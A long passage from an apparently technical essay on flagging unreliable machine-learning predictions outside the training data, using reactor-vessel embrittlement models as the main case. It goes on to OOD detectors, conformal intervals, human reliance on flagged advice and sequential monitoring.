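The test needs a definition of a bad prediction, which should depend on the decision the prediction informs. Overpredicting a vessel's embrittlement only restricts how the operator may run it, whereas underpredicting it is dangerous. An engineer might call a prediction bad if the true shift exceeds it by more than 19 °C, which can be the NRC's whole margin for a plate. If the flag is meant to warn about unreliable error bars, a better definition is an error more than twice the size of the error bar. A flag can work for one definition and fail for another. Schultz and colleagues, for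 example, found that their density score needed a stricter threshold for error bars than for errors.

The engineer then decides what to hide. A random selection leaves cases similar to the hidden ones in the training data, so a harder test hides a whole group, such as all the samples of one steel, or the extreme end of one variable. Ideally, predicting the hidden cases requires the same kind of extrapolation as the real prediction. For the old vessel, surveillance samples at its flux reach a fluence of about 4×10¹⁹, and the real prediction is for 10²⁰, which is 2.5 times higher. The engineer could hide all surveillance samples above 1.6×10¹⁹ at similar fluxes and then predict the ones at 4×10¹⁹. The test-reactor samples can stay in the training data, because they are also available for the real prediction.

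Every part of the flag, including the input scaling and the threshold, must come from the training data alone. If the engineer picks the threshold that works best on the hidden cases and then reports its performance on those same cases, the result will overstate how well the flag works. With several groups, the engineer can choose the threshold using all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each group.

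### False alarms, missed cases and the threshold

Suppose that an engineer hides 1,000 cases and the model gets 100 of them badly wrong. The flag appears when a case's distance from the training data exceeds a threshold. The engineer tries two thresholds:

| Threshold | Result | Bad predictions | Acceptable predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Flagged | 80 | 170 |
| Low | Not flagged | 20 | 730 |
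| High | Flagged | 50 | 40 |
| High | Not flagged | 50 | 860 |

With the low threshold, the flag catches 80 per cent of the bad predictions, but 170 of its 250 warnings are false alarms. With the high threshold, more than half of the warnings are right, but the flag misses half of the bad predictions.

The better threshold depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose every flag leads to an extra laboratory test costing one unit, the test always prevents the harm, and a missed bad prediction costs 20 units. The low threshold costs 250 + 20 × 20, or 650 units, and the high one costs 90 + 50 × 20, or 1,090. Testing every case would cost 1,000 units, and having no flag would cost 2,000. If a missed bad prediction cost only 3 units, the high threshold would be cheaper, at 240 units against 310.

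A test is worthwhile when the chance of a bad prediction exceeds the cost of the test divided by the cost of a miss. If a test costs 1 unit and a miss costs 20, that ratio is 5 per cent. Moving from the high threshold to the low one adds 160 flags, and 30 of those predictions (19 per cent) are bad, so the extra tests are worthwhile. Fewer than 3 per cent of the 750 cases that remain unflagged are bad, so testing all of them would not be worthwhile.

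The best threshold also depends on how common bad predictions are. Hidden groups are usually harder than everyday cases, so they tend to produce more bad predictions. If only 10 in 1,000 predictions were bad in ordinary use, and the flag caught the same shares of good and bad predictions as before, the low threshold would produce 195 flags, of which 8 would be right. The total loss would be 235 units, compared with 200 with no flag and about 149 with the high threshold. A detector's AUROC isn't enough to choose between the thresholds, because it stays the same however rare bad predictions are.

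### Withholding whole databases of steel

Jacobs and colleagues tested their embrittlement ensemble on 4,535 measurements from six groups. Almost half come from PLOTTER, a database of surveillance results from power plants in several countries. The other five groups come from test reactors. IVAR was a programme of controlled experiments at relatively low fluxes. BR2 and ATR2 are named after the Belgian and American reactors that produced them. The last two groups are RADAMO and a collection that accompanied an earlier version of PLOTTER.

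Many of the test-reactor entries record how much stronger the steel became, not how its brittle temperature shifted. The researchers therefore fitted a curve to 303 cases with both measurements and used it to convert one into the other:

$$\Delta T = 0.00067\,(\Delta\sigma)^2 + 0.49\,\Delta\sigma$$

Here Δσ is the rise in yield strength in megapascals. A rise of 100 MPa gives a shift of about 56 °C. The true conversion varies with the steel and the irradiation, so some of the error in the test-reactor groups may come from the conversion used here.

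Each of the ten networks has two layers of 1,024 units, and adding more networks did not improve the predictions. The researchers first withheld a random fifth of the data at a time, then one whole group at a time. They also applied E900-15, the ASTM formula that the NRC's staff used for comparison. The table gives the root-mean-square error in °C, which is the square root of the average squared error:

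| Group | Measurements | Ensemble, random fifth withheld | Ensemble, whole group withheld | E900-15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLOTTER (surveillance) | 2,048 | 11.6 | 18.2 | 13.4 |
| IVAR | 1,464 | 8.0 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Earlier test-reactor collection | 595 | 18.9 | 32.5 | 30.5 |
| RADAMO | 342 | 8.4 | 32.7 | 23.3 |
| ATR2 | 50 | 32.3 | 47.6 | 81.1 |
| BR2 | 36 | 21.9 | 22.5 | 87.0 |
| Overall | 4,535 | 12.2 | 29.3 | 23.3 |

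The 29.3 °C error is a plain average across the six groups, so the 50 measurements from ATR2 count as much as the 2,048 from PLOTTER. Weighting every measurement equally gives about 23.5 °C, which is still almost double the error of the random test.

A random test can mislead, as it did for RADAMO, where the error almost quadrupled when the whole group was left out of the training data. The group contains only ten steels, with about 34 measurements each, so a random test leaves roughly 27 measurements of every steel in the training data. The random test's error of 8.4 °C therefore mostly applies to further measurements on steels already in the training data. Leaving out BR2 made almost no difference to its error, probably because other test reactors had irradiated steel at similar fluxes and fluences.

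ATR2 is the high-fluence group whose samples reached 1.4×10²⁰ at about a hundred times the vessel's flux. Its average shift was 158 °C, compared with 52 °C for the whole database. ATR2 is the only group for which the model's error (47.6 °C) exceeds the database's standard deviation (46 °C), so it is the only one that would fail a test requiring the model to beat a constant prediction. If the limit were the NRC's 19 °C margin for a plate, all six groups except PLOTTER would fail.

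The comparison with E900-15 is less one-sided than it appears from the overall figures. Its developers fitted it to an earlier version of PLOTTER, so its 13.4 °C error there is not from a test on unseen data, although an earlier study found that withholding a quarter of the data raised its error by only about 2 per cent. The fairest comparison is on the five test-reactor groups, which E900-15's developers did not use, with each whole group withheld from the ensemble's training. Weighted by the number of measurements, the error is about 27 °C for the ensemble and 29 °C for E900-15. E900-15 did better than the ensemble on RADAMO and the earlier collection, and far worse on BR2 and ATR2.

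Even this comparison favours the ensemble, because it could learn from four other test-reactor groups each time. When Jacobs and colleagues refitted E900-15 to all the data, its overall error fell from 23.3 to 17.4 °C, but its error on the surveillance data rose to 14.7 °C. Much of the ensemble's advantage therefore seems to come from its additional data, though its flexibility may also help it fit such different groups at once.

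### Why recalibrated error bars can still fail

The ensemble's error bars start from the disagreement among its ten networks. When Jacobs and colleagues divided the errors on test data by this raw disagreement, the ratios had a standard deviation of about 3.2 instead of 1. If the errors were normally distributed, only about 47 per cent of true values would lie within two error bars of the prediction, instead of 95 per cent.

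The researchers corrected this by fitting a formula that turns the disagreement s into a more realistic error bar. With their coefficients, averaged over 50 splits of the data, it is

$$\text{error bar} = 3.12 + 2.04\,s - 0.041\,s^2$$

in °C. A disagreement of 5 °C becomes an error bar of about 12 °C. After the correction, the ratios had a standard deviation very close to 1.

The right correction varies between data sets, so an engineer cannot take a correction from one model and use it for another. In their 2024 study of 33 material properties, Jacobs and colleagues found that a concrete-strength model's error bars were slightly too wide. Recalibration raised the standard deviation of its ratios of actual error to predicted error from 0.87 to 0.97, closer to the ideal of 1.

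The correction is also based on errors for steels like those in the data, and it describes how large the error usually is for a given disagreement among them. Beyond the data, all ten networks may continue the same wrong curve, and the formula then turns their small disagreement into a small error bar. The old vessel's error bar of 13 to 15 °C corresponds to a disagreement of only about 6 °C. That error bar is hardly larger than the typical error of 12.2 °C in the random test and smaller than the typical error for every withheld group, so it gives little sign that the vessel's conditions are unusual.

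The correction formula can itself fail when extrapolated. It is a parabola that peaks at a disagreement of about 25 °C, and at 50 °C it gives an error bar of less than 3 °C. A prediction for an unfamiliar steel could therefore get a small error bar even though the networks disagreed widely. The exact turning point is uncertain because the coefficient of the squared term varied considerably between splits. The NRC's 1988 formula has a similar flaw at high fluence. An engineer can guard against misleadingly small error bars by flagging any disagreement larger than those in the calibration data.

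To test error bars on predictions beyond the data, the engineer has to leave a group out of both the training and the recalibration, then compute the same ratios for that group. For example, if the ATR2 samples received error bars of 15 °C, their typical error of 47.6 °C would be about 3.2 times the error bar. The error bars would be as overconfident as before recalibration.

### Predicting embrittlement at high fluence

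Jacobs and colleagues also looked separately at fluences of 6×10¹⁹ and above. On surveillance samples in this range, the ensemble's error in the random test was 15.2 °C, compared with 17.8 °C for E900-15. Training on all the data, instead of only high-fluence data, had reduced the ensemble's error from 20.7 °C. But both versions of the ensemble were trained on other high-fluence samples, so the test does not show how well a model trained only at low fluence would predict high-fluence samples.

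The EONY formula was developed from a smaller, earlier collection of surveillance data than PLOTTER. Its error was 17.3 °C on all of PLOTTER but 40.5 °C on the high-fluence samples. Testing an old formula on newer data resembles its real use more closely than a random test does, because operators always apply a formula to vessels older than those its developers could study.

*Machine learning predictions of irradiation embrittlement in reactor pressure vessel steels* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that machine learning can sometimes extrapolate better than existing formulas. The training data combined IVAR's slower irradiations, which stop at a moderate fluence, with very fast ones that reach much higher fluences. The model then predicted the hardening of the ATR2 samples more accurately than the older formulas did. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the model's error was 14.7 megapascals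 in random tests and at most 25.5 when the researchers withheld groups of data, equivalent to roughly 9 and 15 °C.

This success is compatible with the ensemble's error of 47.6 °C on the same group. E900-15 and EONY had errors of 81.1 and 55.5 °C there, and a model can be more accurate than both but still too inaccurate for a safety margin. Jacobs and colleagues also trained without six samples that Liu and colleagues had used. Those samples came from an earlier experiment, ATR1, and had reached a fluence of 10²¹.

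The ATR2 test also differed from the old vessel's case because it required the model to interpolate. ATR2's flux lies between those of the slow and fast irradiations in the training data, and ATR1 had reached a higher fluence. The vessel's flux of 3×10¹⁰ is less than half the lowest flux in IVAR, and its fluence is about three times IVAR's highest. The ATR2 result is therefore good evidence that a model can learn how flux and fluence interact between the slow and fast irradiations, but weaker evidence about predictions at fluxes below that range.

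Surveillance data alone gave a less encouraging result. In *Analysis of Radiation Embrittlement Trend Curves*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) fitted three kinds of machine-learning model to a surveillance database. The rule-based and tree-based models fitted it much better than E900-15, but the machine-learning predictions had significant errors when the researchers extrapolated to large fluences. This is unsurprising for the tree-based model, because decision trees predict a constant past the last observation.

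Lee and colleagues concluded that machine learning is useful for finding a preliminary trend, and returned to E900-15 for the final model. They improved its predictions by letting them shift up or down for each group of steels that had the same properties before irradiation. This can correct for a group that is consistently more or less brittle than average, but it would not correct a curve that has the wrong shape at high fluence. Operators face the same difficulty when they fit the NRC's formula to data from their own capsules.

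Engineers can also check predicted curves against physics, without withholding any data. For the same fluence, the ensemble generally predicts less embrittlement at higher flux, which agrees with experiments at low and moderate fluence. But at high fluence its curves cross, and it predicts more embrittlement at higher flux. Jacobs and colleagues think a crossover at very high flux is probably unreliable. In steels containing copper, the crossovers mostly appear at fluences near or above 10²⁰, close to the old vessel's fluence. A crossing is a reason to flag the prediction, although it does not prove an error, unlike in ECCC's checks on creep curves.

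Agreement between models is weaker evidence that they are right when they learned from similar data. For about 80 per cent of 328 steels in American reactors, the E900-15 prediction under life-extension conditions was within one error bar of the ensemble's prediction. But both models learned from largely the same surveillance results, and neither had enough measurements at the vessel's flux and final fluence to correct a shared mistake.

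### When a withheld group is not really new

Databases of crystals contain many more groups to withhold, but most of the tests by Li and colleagues required only interpolation. For example, whichever symmetry class they withheld, their best model still explained over 95 per cent of the variation in energy. A slight distortion can move a crystal from one symmetry class to another with little change to its structure, so removing every cubic crystal leaves many near-copies in the training data.

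Results were also mixed when whole elements were withheld from training. Li and colleagues estimated how densely the training data covered each test material in a two-dimensional map of the model's features. When they withheld magnesium, 76 per cent of the magnesium compounds still lay in well-covered regions, so flagging every compound of an unfamiliar element would have raised many false alarms. When they withheld oxygen, 87 per cent of the oxygen compounds lay outside the covered regions, and the model explained almost none of the variation among them. It explained over 90 per cent of the variation among the remaining oxygen compounds. The density measure therefore separated good predictions from bad ones even within a single withheld group.

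Whether the oxygen predictions count as bad depends on their intended use. The model consistently overestimated the energies, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, so a researcher could have used them to rank oxygen compounds for further study but not to estimate the energies themselves.

The hardest tests can also reverse the ranking of models. On one large database, a random forest was the least accurate of five models in the random test, but the best or second best when Li and colleagues withheld hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen. In another test, a model's error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then rose, while its error on familiar materials kept falling. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) concludes that for molecules too, models that perform well on familiar cases do not always perform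 well on unfamiliar ones. An engineer who chooses a model by its random-test score may choose the wrong one for extrapolation.

Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 OOD detectors in *MOOD*. They trained four kinds of neural network to predict five material properties, each time withholding a class such as oxides or cubic crystals. They then applied the detectors to the networks' features in 264 combinations of property, network and withheld class. Every detector's median AUROC was within 0.01 of 0.5, the score expected from guessing, and the best detector averaged only 0.531.

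To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on examples from both the familiar and the withheld class, though a real detector would have none from the withheld class. For refractive index and one measure of stiffness, the classifier's average AUROC was 0.60, and in some combinations it was almost perfect, so the features contained information that the detectors missed. For the other three properties, even this classifier did no better than guessing, although the materials could differ substantially in composition. A network may be able to predict resistance to compression from average bond stiffness and density, for example, without encoding which elements are present. Yu and colleagues suggest applying detectors directly to composition or structure, which resembles measuring a vessel's distance from the data by its flux and fluence.

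In 111 of the 264 combinations, flagging the whole withheld class would have been a false alarm, because the network's average error on it was no larger than on familiar materials. In the other 153, detection improved as the network's error on the withheld class grew relative to its error on familiar materials. Each doubling of that ratio went with an increase of about 0.18 in the best detector's AUROC, though this relation explained less than half of the variation.

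Yu and colleagues also compared the scores directly with the errors by discarding the predictions that a detector ranked as most unusual. On a scale from 0 (discarding at random) to 1 (discarding the worst predictions first), the detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. The scores helped somewhat in identifying errors, but a user who relied on them would still have kept most of the bad predictions.

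Methods that estimate uncertainty during training may do better. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,375 tasks with withheld materials. It estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and measures how much its prediction changes, and by training a network to predict its own uncertainty. This form of training reduced prediction errors by an average of 70.6 per cent on difficult tasks, and a new measure of uncertainty had the strongest correlation with the errors in most tasks. Such a correlation helps users decide which predictions to check first, but they still have to choose a threshold and test whether the error bars are the right size.

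### The next case may differ in another way

Every test of this kind uses a group that somebody has already measured. The six groups of irradiated steel provide only six examples of unfamiliar conditions. If a seventh group were equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking by error, it would have a one in seven chance of being worse than all six. Reporting ATR2's 47.6 °C as the worst case would therefore be too optimistic even under this favourable assumption. The assumption does not hold for the old vessel, because its combination of low flux and high fluence differs systematically from those of all six groups.

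A test on the extreme end of a variable has a similar limit. Suppose an engineer trains a model on surveillance samples with fluences below 1.6×10¹⁹, and it correctly predicts those at 4×10¹⁹. If a new process begins at 5×10¹⁹, the test cannot reveal it, even though the step from 4×10¹⁹ to the vessel's final fluence is proportionally no larger than the step tested. Withholding steels with one heat treatment from training can expose a different weakness, but only if someone recorded the treatment.

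Repeated testing also makes a withheld group a poorer substitute for new data. If developers adjust the flag each time it misses the ATR2 samples, it will eventually catch them, perhaps by relying on something peculiar to that group. Developers can reduce this problem by withholding groups that differ in several ways, checking the worst result as well as the average, and leaving one group untouched until the design is final.

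An engineer has good reason to reject a flag that misses ATR2's large errors in these tests, but a flag that catches them may still miss large errors for the old vessel. A better test would use measurements that do not exist yet. Before the two EPRI capsules come out in 2027 and 2028, developers could publish their predictions, error bars and flags for the samples inside. Measuring those samples would test all three at high fluence, though not at a flux as low as the vessel's.

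## Acting on the flag and keeping it current

An operator whose vessel gets a flag today has to set its pressure limits before anyone opens those capsules. A flag indicates that the data do not support a prediction, but not what to use instead. The operator can withhold the prediction, widen its interval, use a conservative rule, take a measurement or ask an expert.

Withholding a flagged prediction works when nobody has to act on that case. A researcher screening millions of materials can drop the flagged ones and still have plenty left. A pipe manufacturer that reaches the time limit in ISO 9080 can run tests at higher temperatures before selling the pipe. But a vessel already in service needs a pressure limit, so an operator without a prediction must get the limit from another source.

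A wider interval makes sense if there is a basis for its width, such as calibration data that overlap with the new case or a defensible limit on how steep the curve can be. Otherwise the width is a guess, though it may look calculated. The embrittlement ensemble's typical error on the withheld ATR2 samples was 47.6 °C, so even doubling the old vessel's error bar from 15 to 30 °C could leave it too narrow.

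A conservative rule is suitable when one kind of error is much worse than the other, as long as the rule is still conservative under the new conditions. The NRC's 1988 formula underpredicts embrittlement at high fluence, so an operator who distrusts the ensemble and returns to the formula could end up with a worse estimate.

Only a measurement adds data, and it has to come from the right conditions and arrive before the decision. An expert can help by knowing something the model's inputs leave out, such as how a manufacturer heat-treated a batch of steel, but an expert who sees only the same nine inputs has to extrapolate too.

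### When a test is worth its price

The earlier cost example assumed that a laboratory test always prevents the harm. Real tests are sometimes wrong, and an operator can often avoid the harm without testing by following a conservative rule. Suppose that relying on a bad prediction costs 100 units and that following the rule costs 10 units whether or not the prediction was bad. A test costs 3 units, detects 90 per cent of bad predictions and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good ones. The operator follows the rule if the test rejects the prediction and relies on the prediction otherwise.

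Let p be the chance that the prediction is bad. The expected cost of testing first is

$$3 + p\,(0.9\times 10 + 0.1\times 100) + (1-p)(0.1\times 10) = 4 + 18p$$

The expected costs of the three options are then:

| Chance of a bad prediction | Rely on it | Conservative rule | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 25% | 25 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 13 |

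The test is the cheapest option when p is between about 5 and 33 per cent. Below that range, the operator should rely on the prediction without testing it. Above it, the operator should use the conservative rule without testing, because the test's price plus the harm from bad predictions it misses would exceed the savings from good predictions it clears. If the test's price is above 7.2 units, it is not worth buying at any value of p.

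The range shrinks quickly if the test is less accurate. If the test detects only half of the bad predictions, its expected cost is 4 + 54p, and testing has the lowest expected cost only when p is between about 9 and 11 per cent. A test on a sample irradiated in a test reactor at a hundred times the vessel's flux might be this inaccurate.

Nobody knows p accurately for cases outside the data. Tests on withheld groups give a rough value, which is enough because the operator only needs to know which range p falls in. If p could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent, the accurate test is still the best choice.

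### When to refer a case to a person

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, worked out when referral pays for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. They use conformal prediction to give each case a set of plausible labels. If the set contains one label, the program acts on it. If it contains both labels or neither, a person reviews the case. Referral saves money if a review costs less than

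$$C^{*} = \frac{\text{error cost per case without referral}-\text{error cost per case with referral}}{\text{share of cases referred}}$$

Suppose that 2 per cent of payments are fraudulent, a missed fraud costs 100 units and a false alarm costs 1. Without referral, the program misses 20 per cent of the frauds and blocks 5 per cent of the honest payments, which costs an average of 0.449 units per payment. If it refers 10 per cent of payments to a person, it misses only 5 per cent of the frauds and blocks 1 per cent of the honest payments on its own, which costs 0.110. Referral therefore saves 0.339 units per payment, and because only one payment in ten is reviewed, each review is worth up to 3.4 units.

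This assumes that reviewers are always right. If they are wrong 5 per cent of the time and one in ten of the payments they see is fraudulent, their mistakes cost about 0.5 units per review, and the break-even price falls to about 2.8.

Singh and colleagues tested the approach on 15 data sets in which one outcome was much rarer than the other. With a single cutoff for all cases, the prediction sets sometimes met the overall target while containing the right label for fewer than 1 per cent of the rare cases. A separate cutoff for each outcome raised coverage of the rare cases by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

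They also treat an empty set as a sign that the input is atypical, but this is a weak check because the set depends only on the model's probabilities. It is empty when neither label's probability is high enough. If a network confidently labels an airplane a dog, the set contains only that label, and the program acts on it without review. Referral therefore also needs a separate check on the inputs.

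### How people use advice on unfamiliar cases

Even a correct flag helps only if people respond to it well. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) examined how people rely on a model under covariate shift, when its inputs change. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) also studied how people use a model when inputs shift, in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They trained simple models on one part of a population and tested them on another. Two models predicted the behaviour of criminal defendants. They learned from defendants aged at least 25 or 26 and were then tested on younger ones too. A third model learned to guess people's professions from online biographies of at least 281 characters and was then tested on shorter ones too.

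For each task, Liu and colleagues recruited 1,296 online workers and divided them equally among six conditions, from no help at all to a prediction with explanations that the participants could explore. Every participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people without help and for the model alone:

| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
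|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of release | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending within two years | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

On familiar cases, people with help from the model did worse than the model alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, in large part because the model did worse, but people with its help never did significantly better than the model alone. For young defendants, people and models were both only slightly better than chance.

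In the two tasks about defendants, participants were less likely to repeat the model's wrong answers on unfamiliar cases. The pattern was reversed in the profession task, where participants matched the model more often on short biographies, although the model was weaker there and people working alone were more accurate. Participants found the model's help more useful when explanations let them change the inputs and watch the prediction change, but their answers were no more accurate.

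These participants saw no flag, but *Warnings and Endorsements* reports online experiments that added one. Participants adjusted an algorithm's numerical predictions. Outliers, which are cases unlike the training data, needed larger adjustments than ordinary cases. Participants who saw both kinds of case adjusted them too similarly, and their answers were 143 to 176 per cent further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind.

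A warning on outliers reduced participants' distance from the best prediction by an average of 35 per cent, an endorsement on ordinary cases reduced it by 28 per cent, and both together reduced it by 49 per cent. If participants began with the gap found in the first experiment, those with both labels would still have been about 1.2 to 1.4 times as far from the best prediction as people who saw only one kind of case. The labels also helped with cases just outside the range of the training data, which are the hardest to classify as ordinary cases or outliers.

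General warnings work less well than flags, plausibly because they apply equally to good and bad advice, whereas a flag marks the specific predictions to doubt. Peters and Scharlau gave people advice on classifying images and deliberately made it worse as the experiment went on. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to harm it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from TRR 318, the German research centre where they work. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found in three experiments in a medical setting that warnings made people less likely to adopt a model's biases, but people with the biased model's help still made more errors than people without it.

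AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes experiments in which nurses did not reliably recognise when a model's predictions were wrong, and bad predictions made the nurses' own assessments worse. The researchers' follow-up analysis suggested that the nurses had not simply stopped trying.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. These results imply a policy of letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about and sending the uncertain ones to people. That is sensible for familiar inputs, but a model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar ones, and those cases would never reach a person.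 Flagged cases should therefore go to a person however confident the model is, and the display should probably leave out their confidence figures.

People may also decide better with less detail. In a randomised experiment with loan specialists, Hoong replaced a continuous risk score with a coarser signal based on a threshold derived from theory. They made significantly better decisions with the coarse signal than with the full score or with no AI. This favours a flag with two or three levels over a distance reported to two decimal places, although the experiment tested risk scores rather than measures of novelty.

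The closest test of such a measure is *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, 2021), which turned an out-of-distribution score into a confidence score for users of health software. Participants trusted results with high scores and disregarded those with low ones. This helps only if the score is right, and detectors often score inputs unlike their training data as familiar.

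There is less evidence about intervals. Singh and colleagues cite work by Straitouri and others in which experts who chose from a conformal prediction set did better than experts working without one. Those experts were choosing among labels, which is a different task from an engineer's reading of "100 ± 20 °C". For a decision as serious as a vessel's pressure limits, an operator could adopt a rule that no flagged prediction enters the calculation without test data. That would be safer than depending on how someone reads a warning.

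### Updating the interval as outcomes arrive

Once a model is in use, its errors show whether the intervals are still wide enough. Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 to make use of them. It begins with ordinary conformal prediction at a target miss rate α, but uses an adjustable level $\alpha_t$ for the interval at time t:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

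Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. A miss lowers the level and widens the next interval, while a hit raises the level slightly and narrows the next interval.

With a target of 10 per cent and a γ of 0.05, every miss lowers the level by 0.045 and every hit raises it by 0.005. It takes nine hits to cancel one miss, so the level settles when one interval in ten misses. The table follows five forecasts with a fixed set of 99 calibration errors:

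| Forecast | Level | Half-width of the interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th smallest error | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 95th smallest error | Hit |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94th smallest error | Miss |
| 4 | 0.015 | 99th smallest error | Miss |
| 5 | −0.030 | Infinite | Hit |

The three misses push the level below zero, and the method outputs an infinite interval, which cannot miss. The level then rises by 0.005 per forecast, so the intervals remain infinite for eight forecasts.

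The long-run miss rate approaches the target for any sequence of outcomes. This holds even under concept shift, when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes and weighted conformal prediction fails. But the guarantee applies to the average over time, not to any particular forecast, so a method can meet it by alternating between intervals that are too narrow and intervals that are infinite.

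In practice, the average can also stay off target for a long time. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) compared several versions on nine public data series, using 36 different starting points. The basic method's coverage differed from the target by nine percentage points on average. Some test periods were short and the main comparison used a γ of only 0.005, so the method had little time to adapt. Two alternatives came closest to the target. One divides each error by the average size of the last 20 errors, and the other, conformal PID control, adjusts the interval's width directly.

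### The cost of waiting for outcomes

The update can't use an interval to adjust later ones until the outcome shows whether that interval missed. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) studied the case where each outcome arrives τ steps after its forecast. When τ is 5, the level for forecast 6 depends only on the result of forecast 1, the level for forecast 7 only on the result of forecast 2, and so on. The method in effect splits into five separate sequences, each updated with a fifth of the outcomes.

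If every sequence starts at the target level, and the target is below one half, their limit on the gap between the actual miss rate and the target after T forecasts is

$$\frac{\tau}{T}\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\gamma}+1\right)$$

With the values above, the limit is 19τ/T. After 1,000 forecasts, the miss rate is within 1.9 percentage points of the target if outcomes arrive after one step, but only within 38 points if they arrive after 20 steps. Suppose an operator predicts a vessel's embrittlement 20 years ahead, once a year for 80 years. The limit is then 19 × 20/80 = 4.75, or 475 percentage points. A miss rate can't differ from its target by more than 100 points, so this limit guarantees nothing.

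A late outcome is less useful when the errors change quickly. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the errors' memory, the time over which their correlation falls to about 37 per cent. If each error has a correlation of 0.95 with the next, the memory is about 19.5 steps. The correlation is still 0.77 after a delay of five steps, but only 0.13 after 40, when the outcome is of little use for estimating the current error. In simulations, the ratio of delay to memory predicted the quality of the intervals well for errors of this kind. It predicted it less well when the errors varied in spread or jumped between two regimes.

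If a plant's steel has always embrittled 10 °C more than the model predicts, it will probably continue to do so, and even a 15-year-old capsule result is useful for correcting the model's predictions. But an old result can't be used to detect a process that began after the operator removed the capsule.

### Sequential tests for a shift

Adaptive intervals respond to misses without establishing whether anything has changed. A sequential test does that, and the analyst can check it after every outcome without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm. One version works like a series of bets. A score starts at 1. The analyst multiplies it by 3 whenever a 90 per cent interval misses and by 7/9 whenever it contains the outcome. If the intervals are right, the average multiplier is

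$$0.1\times 3 + 0.9\times\tfrac{7}{9} = 1$$

so the score has no tendency to grow. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. The analyst raises an alarm if it does.

If the miss rate rises to 30 per cent, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of 0.154 per outcome. The logarithm must grow by 3.0 for the score to reach 20, which takes about 20 outcomes. That is about three weeks for a model that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand, and about two centuries for a vessel with one capsule result every ten years. Even the fastest possible alarm requires three misses in a row, which bring the score to 27, and a typical vessel has only three to five capsules.

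The same test can work without outcomes, using only the inputs. The analyst records a "miss" whenever a new input is farther from the training data than 90 per cent of the calibration inputs were. An alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but not that the predictions have become worse, and the test can't detect concept shift. For an ageing fleet the alarm is inevitable, because fluence only increases. The test is more useful for detecting unexpected changes, such as a faulty temperature sensor or a batch of steel with unusual chemistry.

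Acting on predictions can also distort the outcomes used to monitor a model. When a model predicts that a patient is at high risk, doctors may give preventive treatment that keeps the patient well, which makes a useful prediction look wrong. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues describe the simple remedy of monitoring only untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment has not altered. But these patients may differ from the rest, since doctors chose not to treat them.

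If an operator tests only flagged cases, all the new outcomes come from those cases, and nobody would notice if the unflagged predictions started to fail. The operator can avoid this by also testing a small random sample of unflagged cases.

### What remains when ageing takes decades

A vessel's future inputs are much easier to predict than its outcomes. At a flux of 3×10¹⁰, a vessel takes about 42 years at full power to reach a fluence of 4×10¹⁹, where surveillance samples at that flux become scarce. An operator can therefore calculate decades ahead when the flag will appear and plan to test a capsule before then.

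Operators can also pool their results. A sequential test that needs 20 outcomes is impractical for one plant but practical for a fleet whose laboratories had tested 48 capsules above 3×10¹⁹ by 2021. Pooling detects errors that the plants share, but it can hide a plant whose steel differs from the average. The NRC's staff found a different trend at each of three reactors.

A faster measurement can sometimes replace a slow one. In cable insulation, for example, measuring oxygen consumption near the service temperature can reveal a change in the ageing process years before the insulation cracks.

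The flag also needs updating. New measurements extend the support, and retraining changes the model's errors, so the operator should retest the thresholds each time. The operator should also store every prediction with the version of the model and data behind it, and recheck old predictions when either one changes, because some will lose their flags and others will gain them.

Updating the flag can't be fully automatic. EPRI's 24 new measurements have about four times the old vessel's flux, but adding them to the training data could immediately remove the vessel's flag if the distance measure gives flux little weight.

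### What regulators ask for

Aviation has the most developed official vocabulary for the conditions in which an AI system may operate. In its guidelines, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the operational domain of a whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its machine-learning part. The ODD, much like an applicability domain, sets out the operating conditions for which the developers designed that part. EASA also asks developers to build in a check that inputs stay within the ODD in both range and distribution, which comes close to a flag on every prediction.

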